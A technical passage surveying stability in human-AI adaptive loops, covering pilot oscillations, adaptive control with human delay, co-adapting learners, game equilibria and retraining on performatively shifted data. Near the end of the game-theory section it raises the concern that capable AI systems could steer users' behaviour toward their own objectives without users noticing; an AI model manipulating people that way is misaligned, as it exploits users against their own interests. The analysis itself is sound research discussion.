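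Category III covers strongly nonlinear cases in which the machine or the pilot's behaviour changes partway through. An assistant causes such a change whenever it switches modes, turns itself off or installs an updated model. If the change doubles the machine's sensitivity, ω_c for the user in the example jumps to 6, the product of ω_c and the 0.3 s delay becomes 1.8, and the swings grow until the user adjusts. The user may also cause the change by controlling much more tightly as a task reaches its hardest moment.

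Oscillations in Categories II and III can start abruptly in an aircraft that was easy to control moments before, so a cautious, step-by-step test can miss them. They are also hard to predict, and the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), which contains the National Academies' chapter, found no general criteria for either category.

### When the controller adapts

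So far the machine has followed fixed rules between changes of mode. In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the machine should respond to commands in a reference model. The controller compares the machine with this model and continually adjusts its own parameters to reduce the difference. *Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures* (Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the stability of such a system when the commands come from a person with a reaction delay.

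The system has two loops. The inner loop contains the controller, the reference model and a machine with some unknown properties. In the outer loop, a person issues commands based on the error, which is the difference between the machine's state and a target. Linear equations represent the person's response to the error τ seconds earlier, and they do not include learning.

The proof has two steps. Yucelen and colleagues first show that the gap between the machine and the reference model stays bounded whatever the person commands. That isn't enough for stability, because the person's commands also drive the reference model, and the machine could follow it faithfully while both ran off without limit. They therefore combine the states of the reference model and the person into one vector φ, which obeys

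φ′(t) = A₀·φ(t) + A_τ·φ(t−τ) + bounded terms

The whole system stays bounded and the gap shrinks to zero if every root s of det(sI − A₀ − A_τ·e^(−τs)) = 0 has a negative real part. The π/2 limit for the crossover model came from the same kind of test, with a single gain instead of matrices.

The two matrices contain only properties of the person and the reference model, not the machine's unknown properties or the controller's learning rate. Slowing the adaptation would therefore not stabilize an unstable loop in this setting, but changing the reference model might. The learning rate mattered in the previous section's worked model, where it set the gain, because the assistant acted on old readings. Here the controller receives the machine's state without delay. An assistant that has to infer its user's intention from recent behaviour is closer to the worked model.

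Yucelen and colleagues also examine when the loop is stable however long the delay is. A necessary condition is k_p < 1, where k_p is the person's steady-state gain, the size of the command eventually produced per unit of constant error. Keeping the gain this low leaves a large error, because in this model the machine settles at k_p/(1 + k_p) of a constant target. With k_p = 0.95, it gets only 49% of the way there. The operator in the crossover model keeps correcting until a constant error is gone, so the steady-state gain is unlimited and the loop cannot be stable for every delay.

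Their simulations use the pitch motion of a Boeing 747 and a standard pilot model with a gain, a lead, a lag and a delay. At one setting of the controller, the loop was stable with a pilot delay of 0.2 s and unstable with 0.5 s. At the longer delay, making the pilot respond slightly faster (moving the pole of the pilot model from −0.175 to −0.2) destabilised it. Yucelen and colleagues also varied the penalty on large control movements, which shapes the reference model. The loop was stable for small and large penalties but unstable in between, and the unstable range widened as the delay increased. Making a stable controller gentler could therefore destabilise the loop. No people took part, so the simulations test the mathematics but not whether real pilots resemble the model. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020) applies the same two-step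 argument to a flexible drone.

### A shared budget for adaptation, switching and delay

An AI agent can do more than tune parameters. It can switch strategies, wait for an external tool, reorganise its own components or revise its goals. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* brings these together in a single condition. Let γ be the rate at which deviations would die out if the agent changed nothing. The system is stable if

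γ > L_θ·ρ + L_d·η + β·τ̄ + (ln ν_σ)/τ_σ + (ln ν_c)/τ_c

Here ρ is the speed of adaptation, η the speed at which the agent revises its goals or design, and τ̄ the largest total delay. The agent switches strategies every τ_σ seconds on average and reorganises itself every τ_c seconds. The other symbols measure how much each activity reduces stability. All five terms share one limit, so an agent that adapts faster must switch less often. Always choosing the strategy that looks best at the moment can destabilise the system, even if each strategy is stable when used alone.

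The theorem proves that deviations shrink exponentially when the inequality and its assumptions hold, but not that a system violating the inequality is unstable. The delay term β·τ̄ is one of those assumptions, and the theorem treats input from people as an outside signal that doesn't depend on what the agent does. It therefore doesn't cover the loop through the user, which is the one that matters for an assistant.

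The simulations are of small systems with two modes of control. In one run, γ was 0.609, the destabilizing terms subtracted from it totalled 0.392, and the system settled. In another, those terms totalled 5.27 and the system diverged. These cases are too far apart to locate the stability boundary, but a separate set of runs narrows it down. With no adaptation or delay, the formula requires at least 1.30 s between switches, and the simulated limit was between about 1.2 and 1.35 s. With the same constants, a delay of 0.24 s alone would bring the total up to γ. The paper describes a total above γ as a reliable early sign of instability, but only the simulated examples support this, since the theorem proves only that the system is stable when the total is below γ.

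### Remedies and their costs

Lowering the gain is the simplest remedy. With a total delay of 0.5 s, the user in the example can restore the 38° margin by reducing ω_c from 3 to 1.8. Under McRuer and Krendel's approximate law for slowly wandering targets, the typical error is inversely proportional to ω_c, so this reduction increases the error by two thirds. Avoiding overshoot altogether requires keeping ω_c·τ below 1/e, or 0.37, which makes the error about four times as large as at ω_c = 3. An assistant could try to lower the gain by scaling down the user's commands, but an operator who adapts as the crossover model describes will give larger commands and restore the original gain.

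Prediction can partly offset the delay by acting on where the machine is about to be. Suppose the assistant adds 0.2 s of latency and compensates by extrapolating the error 0.2 s ahead from its current rate of change. The phase margin recovers from 4° to 19°, but doesn't return to 38° because extrapolation also raises the gain. Extrapolation also more than doubles any tremor or sensor noise at 10 rad/s. A predictor built on a full model of the machine can do better if the model is accurate, but accuracy is harder to maintain when the machine adapts, because the model has to be updated as the machine changes.

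Rate limits can help or harm, depending on what they limit. Capping how fast the assistant revises its parameters keeps the adaptation term of the stability budget small, but the assistant then adjusts more slowly to a user who is changing. Capping how fast the moment-to-moment command can change can produce a Category II oscillation. For switching, *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* proposes hysteresis, in which the agent changes strategy only after its decision score has crossed a whole band around zero. If the band extends *h* on either side and the score changes by at most *M* per second, switches are at least 2*h*/*M* seconds apart. Hysteresis also keeps the agent longer on a strategy that is no longer the best.

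Passivity is a stricter guarantee, suited to devices that push back on the user's hand. A passive device never gives out more energy than it has taken in and stored, and two passive systems connected together can't generate a growing oscillation. A simulated spring stops being passive when its force is delayed. If the hand moves back and forth with amplitude *A* and angular frequency ω against a spring of stiffness *K*, and the force arrives τ seconds late, the spring gives out a net πKA²·sin(ωτ) of energy in every cycle. A damper of strength *B* absorbs πBωA². Since sin(ωτ) never exceeds ωτ, a damper with *B* = *K*τ makes the device passive at every frequency. For a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a delay of 0.05 s, a hand moving at 0.3 metres per second meets 3 newtons of drag, even when oscillation is unlikely. The guarantee also requires the user to be passive, and a user caught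 in an oscillation may be adding energy to it. Passivity has no obvious counterpart for a tutor or a chatbot, which exchange no mechanical energy with the user.

### People who change strategy

All these calculations assume that the user follows a known rule. Before the Second World War, the British researchers W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan objected that pilots change their methods from one machine to the next, and that "the various laws possible to a pilot are too numerous for a general analysis". McRuer and Krendel quote them and reply that pilots adapt in a regular way. The crossover model allows the operator's rule to change and fixes only the combined behaviour of operator and machine. This answers the objection for the conditions of the experiments, which used a practised operator, a machine that stayed the same and a target that moved unpredictably.

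Outside those conditions, the objection still largely applies. People respond to more than the error when they can see the target separately or recognise a pattern in its movement, and they may make some corrections in separate bursts. The National Academies report that in some oscillations the pilot responds to the error at first but later moves the stick in step with the swing. The typical oscillation frequency is then 4 to 10 rad/s, compared with 2 to 5 rad/s while the pilot is still responding to the error, so a designer who checked only the lower range would miss these oscillations.

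An assistive AI can estimate its user's gain and delay continuously instead of assuming fixed values. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* describes a system, based on the crossover model, that tracks a pilot's gain and delay during flight tasks. Its estimates lag behind sudden changes in the pilot's strategy.

Another approach is to model the operator's adaptation. Tohidi and Yildiz (2022), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, give the simulated pilot an adaptive rule that restores the crossover form when the machine's behaviour is uncertain. In their experiments with human operators, the model's responses were similar to the operators'. This suggests that engineers can include a changing operator in a stability proof, though it doesn't establish that people use the same rule.

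According to *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022), earlier models that paired an adaptive pilot with an adaptive controller left out the pilot's delay. Once the delay is included, the pilot model has to predict the future state of a controller that is still adapting.

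## Theory of two learners that adapt to each other

In the adaptive pilot models, adaptation has a known target for pilot and machine together, the crossover form. A user and an assistant often have no such target. Each changes its behaviour to reduce its own loss while the other is also changing. The user's loss might combine mistakes and tiredness, and a device's might combine mistakes and battery use.

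Let h be the user's effort, m the machine's help, and f_H and f_M the costs to each. The standard model of learning is the gradient step. In every round, each party finds how steeply its cost rises with its own action and moves the other way:

h(t+1) = h − α·∂f_H/∂h

m(t+1) = m − β·∂f_M/∂m

Here α and β are the two learning rates, and both slopes describe what would happen if the other party stayed put.

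Treating the machine's help as fixed is harmless when only the user is learning. If the help never changes, a small enough step always lowers the user's cost f_H, so the user can't return to an earlier, costlier effort and repeat the cycle. When the machine is also learning, the user's step lowers f_H for the help the machine was giving, but the machine has since moved, and its move may have raised f_H by more than the user's step lowered it. The pair can therefore cycle even if every step lowers the cost of the learner who takes it, given what the other was doing. *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden) points out that a single learner's stable end point is always locally optimal, whereas several learners can cycle endlessly or settle at points that are not optimal.

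### Amplifying help and compensating help

The simplest example is linear, and like the earlier worked model it is an illustration with no data behind it. Measure h and m as deviations from a fixed point, so that both are zero there:

h(t+1) = h − α(h + p·m)

m(t+1) = m − β(m + q·h)

Here p is how much the user eventually eases off for each extra unit of help, and q is how much help the machine eventually adds for each unit of missing effort. A negative q means the machine adds help when the user does more. Adapting alone, either party would settle at any learning rate between 0 and 2. If both respond in full, one after the other, an extra unit of user effort becomes pq units. The feedback therefore has the same sign as pq.

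In the first example, a machine amplifies effort, as a powered exoskeleton might, while the user eases off (p = 1, q = −3). The table starts with one unit too much effort and uses α = 0.6 throughout.

| Round | Effort, β = 0.6 | Help, β = 0.6 | Effort, β = 0.2 | Help, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.92 | 1.44 | −0.20 | 0.72 |
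| 3 | −1.23 | −1.08 | −0.51 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −2.65 | −0.48 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.65 | −0.78 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 2.66 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| 7 | −1.15 | 3.10 | 0.22 | −0.23 |
| 8 | −2.32 | −0.82 | 0.23 | −0.05 |

When the machine adapts at the higher rate, extra effort by the user brings a surge of help, and the user eases off. The machine then withdraws its help, and the user has to push harder than before. Each round, the swings grow by about 11%, whereas with the slower machine they shrink by about 18%.

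To find the limit, try a solution in which each deviation is z times the one before, as in the earlier model:

z² − (2 − α − β)z + 1 − α − β + αβ(1 − pq) = 0

For an oscillation, the last three terms and the 1 before them add up to the square of the length of z, so the swings shrink only if that sum is below 1. Dividing through by αβ gives

1/α + 1/β > 1 − pq

When pq = −3, stability requires 1/α + 1/β > 4, and no other condition matters for learning rates up to 1. If the user and the machine both learn at a rate of 0.6, the sum is 3.33 and the system is unstable. Slowing the machine to 0.2 raises the sum to 6.67, which makes the system stable. A designer who doesn't know the user's rate can ensure stability for every α up to 1 by keeping β below one third.

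Timescale separation, which means making one party adapt much more slowly than the other, works here. Slowing both parties to 0.4, which gives a sum of 5, also works.

Many rehabilitation robots fill in for missing effort. If such a machine adds 1.5 units of help for each missing unit (p = 1, q = 1.5), a user who does slightly too little gets more help, eases off further, which rehabilitation researchers call slacking, and gets more help again. At z = 1, the left-hand side of the equation for z equals αβ(1 − pq), which is negative whenever pq is above 1. The equation then has a solution above 1 for any positive learning rates, so some deviation always grows.

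Slowing the machine's adaptation delays the drift away from the fixed point but does not prevent it. With α = 0.6, a deviation doubles in about 5 rounds at β = 0.6, in 10 rounds at β = 0.2 and in 73 rounds at β = 0.02, so the slowest machine would look stable in a short trial. A user who begins slightly above the fixed point gets less and less help instead, so with a limit at each end the system becomes the bistable loop described earlier.

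A smaller q fixes the second failure, which depends on how much help the machine aims to give. Adjusting the learning rates fixes only the first. If the machine replaces only 0.8 units for each missing unit, pq is 0.8 and the pair can settle. The safe value of q also depends on the user, and someone who eases off by 1.5 units for each unit of help needs a q below 0.67.

### Unequal learning rates

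Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, derive stability conditions that hold close to a fixed point and also cover curved costs. They distinguish stable fixed points from Nash equilibria, which are easy to confuse because a fixed point can be either one without being the other. At a Nash equilibrium, neither party can lower its cost by changing only its own action. For the local version that they use, it is enough that each party's cost is flat in the direction of its own action and curves upwards on both sides.

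Let τ = β/α be the ratio of the learning rates. In the limit of very small steps, the deviations follow

h′ = a·h + b·m

m′ = τ(c·h + d·m)

where a and d are minus the curvatures of the two parties' own costs, and b and c describe how each responds to the other. The fixed point is stable if a + τd < 0 and ad − bc > 0. At a Nash equilibrium of this kind a and d are both negative, so the first condition holds for any ratio, and the second doesn't contain τ at all. A Nash equilibrium that is stable at one ratio is therefore stable at every ratio.

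In both linear examples, the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium and the second condition becomes pq < 1, which holds for the amplifying machine but not for the compensating one. The amplifying machine's swings grow only because the steps are large, and they disappear in the limit of small steps. Chasnov and colleagues also give the test for finite steps, which is the test on the length of z used above.

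If a stable point is not a Nash equilibrium, its stability depends on τ, the ratio of the second player's learning rate to the first's. One of the paper's examples is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with a = 0.4, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. The first player is at a local peak of its own cost and could lower that cost by moving either way, but the second player's responses keep pushing it back. The first condition is now 0.4 − τ < 0, so the second player must learn at more than 0.4 times the first player's rate. Slowing the second player to a hundredth of the first player's rate makes the point unstable, so slowing one party down is not always safe.

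In a companion paper, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) treat players who each choose several numbers at once, which suits a decoder with many parameters and a user with many muscles. Nash equilibria of zero-sum games remain stable at any ratio of learning rates, but in other games an equilibrium that is stable at one ratio can be unstable at another. In their numerical example, timescale separation also made learning converge faster. All these results concern small deviations from equilibrium and learners who follow exact slopes without delay, and whether people learn that way is an empirical question.

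### Learners with a common goal

Much of the theory of assistive devices assumes that the user and the device minimize the same quantity, usually the task error. In the linear example this makes p equal to q, so pq is a square and can't be negative, which rules out the spiral of the amplifying machine. If the two take turns, each careful step also lowers the shared quantity, so the argument for a single learner applies again. If they move at the same time, their combined steps can still overshoot.

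Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, simulated a human and a machine as two linear learners with a joint cost function. At some settings the learners stalled or got out of step with each other. They converged quickly over a broad range of settings, which was defined by the machine's learning rate. Mid-range rates worked best, largely regardless of what the human did. An experiment on cursor control gave the same ranking of learning rates.

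The linear example shows why the pair can do badly when the machine adapts too slowly or too quickly. Let p = q = 0.9 and α = 0.5. At β = 0.05, the slowest deviation shrinks by only 0.9% a round, because the user and machine compensate for each other's errors, which leaves little for either to correct. At β = 1 it shrinks by 6.6% a round. At β = 1.8 the pair oscillates, and the swings grow by 22% a round, although the machine would settle at this value of β if the user held still.

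Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) argue in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the machine may not need to learn during use if it and the user are both reducing the same error. The user's encoder turns intentions into neural activity, and the machine's decoder interprets that activity. Co-adaptation, in which user and machine improve in turn, is one way to search for the encoder and decoder that together produce the least error. It can't do better than that pair, so an engineer who can compute the pair in advance can install its decoder, keep it fixed and leave only the user to learn.

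The proof is almost trivial, so the result depends mainly on its assumptions. Merel and colleagues assume a linear encoder, a Kalman filter as the decoder (a standard method that combines noisy readings with a prediction of movement) and squared error as the cost. They also assume that the user knows this cost, wants to lower it and can find the encoder that suits the decoder. A penalty keeps the neural signals from becoming unrealistically strong or too unlike the user's natural activity. If the engineer gets the user's cost or limits wrong, the precomputed decoder may not be the best one. Merel and colleagues argue that adaptive decoders implicitly depend on the same assumptions.

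Four able-bodied people tested the method. A motion sensor tracked their arms, and the movements were converted into six channels of simulated neural activity, some much noisier than others. The precomputed decoder relied mainly on the clean channels, even when people then had to move their hands vertically to move a cursor sideways. They learned this within minutes and in nearly every case reached more targets than with a decoder fitted to their natural movements. In one condition, two participants did about equally well with both decoders because their natural movements happened to use a clean channel. Neither decoder adapted during use, so the test shows that people can learn an unnatural fixed decoder, but not how that compares with co-adaptation.

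The bound applies to the final error, not the time needed to reach it, and it assumes that the signals don't drift. An adaptive decoder could still speed up people's learning or track changes in the recordings.

De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that co-adaptation works better than learning by the user alone. Her simulated user makes movements described by eight numbers, and the interface turns them into a cursor position described by two, so some combinations of movements don't move the cursor. The user learns by repeating movements that do. The interface has no information about the task and adjusts its mapping towards the movements that the user makes most.

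De Santis ran every combination of 20 user rates and 20 interface rates, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Each run lasted 40,000 steps, or about 10 to 15 minutes of practice, and she repeated it 20 times. She measured the angle between the movements the user favoured and the movements the interface passed on. Equal rates gave the smallest final angle, 0.9° on average. The average over all combinations was 11.5°, compared with at least 40° when the interface stayed fixed. The worst results came from pairing a fast interface with a very slow user, or a very fast user with a slow interface.

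The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Merel and colleagues compare co-adaptation with the best fixed decoder, used by someone who finds the matching encoder. De Santis compares it with an ordinary fixed interface, used by someone who often gets stuck on a poor solution because each movement resembles the one before. An adaptive interface helps such a user by adapting partly to their movements. The user still learns, and De Santis's simulated users changed their movements more with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one.

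De Santis's preference for equal learning rates seems to conflict with timescale separation, and she notes that Igual and colleagues found unequal rates more likely to converge with a muscle-controlled device. One likely reason for the conflict is that her two learners reduce the same angle, so neither undoes the other's work. With an amplifying machine and a user who eases off, rates that are equal and high cause problems. When the user's rate is unknown, she recommends a slow interface with a rate near 0.001, because a rate that is too low somewhat reduces speed and efficiency, while one that is too high can destabilise the pair. Her user model followed the recorded learning of ten people fairly closely, but the co-adaptation simulations all start from one person's data and measure how efficiently the user's movements drive the cursor, not task success.

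### Taking turns

With many devices, the user and the device choose between a few distinct strategies rather than adjusting gradually. Suppose a patient and a rehabilitation robot each have modes A and B and do well only when their modes match. If the patient is in A and the robot is in B, and both switch at the same time, they are still mismatched, and they can keep switching forever. If they take turns, their modes match after the first switch.

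*Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen actions determine the probability of each next state. Some parts of the state belong to the patient and some to the robot, and the patient and robot both influence the rest. One of them finds its best policy and signals that it has finished, and then the other adapts.

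Their first theorem guarantees that the pair reaches a Nash equilibrium if neither party's best choice depends on the part of the state that belongs to the other. The proof treats patient and robot as one decision-maker with a single measure of value, which every update then raises or leaves unchanged. The equilibrium may still be poor. Their second theorem adds the condition that one party has a policy that is best whatever the other does, and the pair then reaches the best policies within two rounds. This breaks the feedback loop because that party no longer needs to respond to the other. In the linear example, the added condition would set p or q to zero.

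Su and colleagues generated 1,000 small models at random. The first condition held in 516 and the second in 150. The pair reached the best equilibrium in 652 models, including every model that met both conditions, so the conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. In one model, the pair settled at a value of 9.81 when 9.99 was available. Making the robot choose at random a tenth of the time allowed the pair to reach the better equilibrium.

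Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Human Machine Co-adaption Interface via Cooperation Markov Decision Process System*, found in simulation that changing how a patient and a robot revise their policies can reduce the problems caused by each one's policy changing while the other learns. One such change lets the patient switch only when the expected gain exceeds a threshold. With future rewards discounted by 10% a step, this rule lowers total value by at most ten times the threshold. The analysis leaves out simultaneous updates, which had oscillated more often in the group's earlier work. No patients took part, and a real patient would have to hold one strategy while the robot adapts and then recognise when to change.

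### Three kinds of equilibrium

Knowing that a pair settles leaves open where it settles, and that depends on what each party anticipates. Suppose effort and help should add up to 6. Both parties dislike a shortfall, the user dislikes effort, and the machine's cost rises with the help it gives:

f_H = (6 − h − m)² + h²

f_M = (6 − h − m)² + m²

The user's best response to m is h = (6 − m)/2, and the machine's best response to h is m = (6 − h)/2. Both equations hold at h = m = 2, which is the **Nash equilibrium**.

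At a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one party leads by choosing first, anticipating the other's best response. If the machine leads, its designer can substitute the user's best response into f_M. The user adds half a unit of effort for each unit of help the machine withholds, so f_M is smallest at m = 1.2, where the user supplies 2.4.

At a **conjectural equilibrium**, each party has a conjecture about how the other's action will change with its own. The conjectures are consistent if they match how the other party responds. Here, each party would expect the other to withdraw about 0.38 units for every unit it adds, so both would add less. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each party expects no response.

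| Arrangement | Effort | Help | User's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Stackelberg, machine leads | 2.40 | 1.20 | 11.52 | 7.20 |
| Consistent conjectures | 1.66 | 1.66 | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| Lowest combined cost | 2.40 | 2.40 | 7.20 | 7.20 |

None of the three equilibria reaches the lowest combined cost, and better anticipation on both sides leaves both worse off than at Nash.

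A user can become the leader without intending to if the assistant adapts fast enough. Suppose the machine settles at its best response before the user's next attempt. A user who tries different levels of effort and keeps whichever works best for them will then end at an effort of 1.2 with help of 2.4, which is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the user as leader. Timescale separation therefore affects both whether a pair settles and where. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, derives formulas for these equilibria, and *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) describes three experiments that test such predictions on people.

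### Using a model of the other party

Learning can be more stable when one party has a model of the other. With both learning rates at 0.6, the swings with the amplifying machine grew by 11% a round. If the machine responds to the effort the user is about to make instead of the effort just made, the swings shrink by 60% a round. The model has to be roughly right, because the pair becomes unstable again if the machine's model overstates by more than about 58% how much the user eases off. With the compensating machine, prediction speeds up the runaway from 13% to 21% a round, because the machine reacts sooner to the loss of effort that its own help will cause.

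Merel, Fox and colleagues, in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, tested this idea on a simulated decoder. User and decoder each estimated the other's current settings from what they observed, then optimised their own. The decoder was fitted to a prediction of the user's next, improved encoder. Over 20 simulated runs, this gave better results than ordinary co-adaptation, in which the decoder is fitted to the current encoder. The simulated user estimated and optimised perfectly, which favours a decoder that relies on predicting the user. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden likewise report that conjectures can stabilise learning and give better performance than Nash play. The performance gain depends on the cost functions, as the table shows.

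A designer can also use this knowledge to steer the user, by committing the machine to a rule that the user will learn instead of a fixed amount of help. This is called a reverse Stackelberg game. Suppose the machine in the last example matches the user's effort unit for unit. More effort now brings more help, and the user's best effort is 2.4. Each party's cost is then 7.2, which is lower than at the Nash equilibrium, and their combined cost is as low as possible. If the machine supplies only half a unit of help per unit of effort, the user's effort rises to 2.77, the machine's cost falls to 5.33, and the user's cost rises to 11.08.

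A designer who tuned the rule only to lower f_M would choose something close to the second version. The user would get no warning from their own learning, because under either rule each change of effort lowers their own cost. Chasnov raises this concern about highly capable AI systems, which might find ways to pursue their objectives by influencing people's behaviour without those people realising it.

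## Theory of retraining on users the system has changed

The retraining loop is the slowest of the loops described earlier. Developers fit each new model to users of the old version, and its release changes those users again. One example is a chatbot that developers retrain on its users' approval.

Distribution drift is any change over time in the process that generates the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates drift with outside causes from performative drift, which the model itself causes. For a model that predicts hospital readmissions, an ageing population is an outside cause, since patients would age whichever model the hospital used. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example of performative drift in which a computer game picks an opponent to suit a player's record, and the choice changes the record.

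Retraining on fresher data brings the model closer to its users if the drift comes from outside, but if the model causes the drift, each retraining also causes another shift. In principle, developers can tell the two apart by leaving the model unchanged, because drift that the model causes stops once users have finished responding to it. In practice, both often happen at once. In the second Deep Thought trial, for example, a new hint policy coincided with a lockdown. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model the two kinds of drift together and ask when retraining can track a target that also moves by itself.

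### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a record z, which holds a person's features and the outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes records come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of records that results when model θ is in use. In each round of retraining, developers choose the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t)), where θ(t) is the current model.

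A model is **performatively stable** if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, so that it is the best model for that data. It is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces itself. Finding an optimal model therefore requires knowing how users would respond to models that nobody has released.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between the two. Suppose half of a tutor's exercises are easy and half are hard. The tutor predicts success with probability 0.5 + θ on easy exercises and 0.5 − θ on hard ones. Its predictions affect the students, whose true chances of success are 0.7 + 0.2θ on easy exercises and 0.3 − 0.2θ on hard ones. The stable model has θ = 0.25, and its predictions, 75% and 25%, are exactly right.

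The optimal model has θ = 0.33. It predicts success rates of 83% on easy exercises and 17% on hard ones, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because extreme predictions make students' results more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Part of that gain comes from students failing hard exercises more often.

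Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when users are not very sensitive to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. The loss measures only how well the model predicts, so a low loss does not show that its users are doing well.

### When retraining converges

The convergence condition involves three quantities, and two of the letters have different meanings from those in earlier sections:

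- ε is the sensitivity of the users. When the model's parameters change by one unit, the distribution of records moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. Moving the parameters one unit away from the best model raises the slope of the loss by at least γ.
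- β is the most that this slope can change when either the parameters or the data change by one unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β.

If two models are a distance r apart, their users' data differ by at most εr. At any given parameters, this difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr. Retraining on the first model's data gives a model where the slope for those data is zero, so the slope there for the second model's data is at most βεr. Slopes rise by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the minimum for the second model's data is at most (εβ/γ)r away. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point.

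Convergence can still be slow. If εβ/γ is 0.8 and each retraining removes only the guaranteed minimum, a fifth of the remaining deviation, then reducing the deviation below 1% of its initial size takes 21 retrainings, or nearly two years at one a month.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, it can fail when a small change in the prediction causes a large change in users' need. Suppose an assistant gives full help whenever the predicted need is at least 0.5, and that users' need is 0 with help and 1 without it. No model is stable, and retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. However, the condition is stricter than many systems require. In a simulation of loan applicants, retraining by small gradient steps converged at several sensitivities, none of which met the condition for that method.

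### Help that lowers the need it predicts

Now let θ be an assistant's estimate of its users' need. Without help the need is 1. The assistant helps in proportion to its estimate, and each unit of estimated need changes the actual need by ε, which is negative if the help works. Developers who minimize squared error set the new estimate to the average need in the logs:

θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t)

Here ε can be positive or negative, and the sensitivity is its absolute value. With squared error, γ equals β, so the condition is that ε lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues work through this equation only for positive ε.

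| Retraining | Estimate, ε = −0.8 | Estimate, ε = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| 3 | 0.840 | 1.240 |
| 4 | 0.328 | −0.488 |
| 5 | 0.738 | 1.586 |
| 6 | 0.410 | −0.903 |

The first version gives no help, so the need measured from the logs is 1. The second version therefore helps a great deal, the measured need drops, and the developers cut the help. With ε = −0.8, the swings shrink by a fifth with each retraining and the estimate settles at 1/(1 − ε) = 0.556. With ε = −1.2, the swings grow by a fifth with each retraining, or, if the need can't fall below zero, the estimates alternate between 0 and 1.

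Retraining discards the old estimate entirely, which is equivalent to a gain of 1 − ε. The two columns therefore have gains of 1.8 and 2.2, one below and one above the limit of 2 in the worked model without delay.

If help raises the need for help, ε is positive and the estimates do not alternate. At ε = 0.5, they rise smoothly to 2. The final model is stable and perfectly accurate, but its users need twice as much help as they would without it. At ε = 1 or above, the estimates grow without limit.

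### Users who respond gradually

The distribution map assumes that users have fully responded to a model by the time developers collect the next round of data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) instead lets the data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In one of its examples, the population moves a fixed share of the way towards its full response at each step.

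Suppose that share is half, and ε = −1.2. If the developers leave a model in place for n steps, users close all but 0.5^n of the gap between their old need and their eventual response. Retraining on the latest data then multiplies the deviation from the stable estimate by

1 − 2.2(1 − 0.5^n)

| Steps between retrainings | Share of the response visible in the data | Multiplier per retraining | Steps until the deviation is 1% of its first value |
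|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | −0.65 | 22 |
| 3 | 87.5% | −0.93 | 180 |
| 4 | 93.75% | −1.06 | never |
| Very many | 100% | −1.20 | never |

Retraining every one, two or three steps is stable, but retraining less often is not. At each retraining, the developers replace the whole estimate with what the latest data show, so waiting longer does not make the revision gentler. After one step the data show only half of an excessive response, so the new estimate is close to the stable one, but after many steps they show all of it and the new estimate overshoots.

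Small learning rates help for a related reason. They make each revision smaller, whereas a longer interval only makes revisions less frequent. Suppose the developers wait until users have fully responded but then move the estimate only halfway towards the logged need. The multiplier is 1 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.10, the same as for full retraining after every step, where users' slow response halves the revision.

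Brown and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants fell into three groups that learned about each new model at different times. The lender either retrained in every round or waited three rounds for every group to catch up. When applicants responded less strongly to the model, waiting required fewer retrainings, but retraining in every round took less time overall in every setting they tried.

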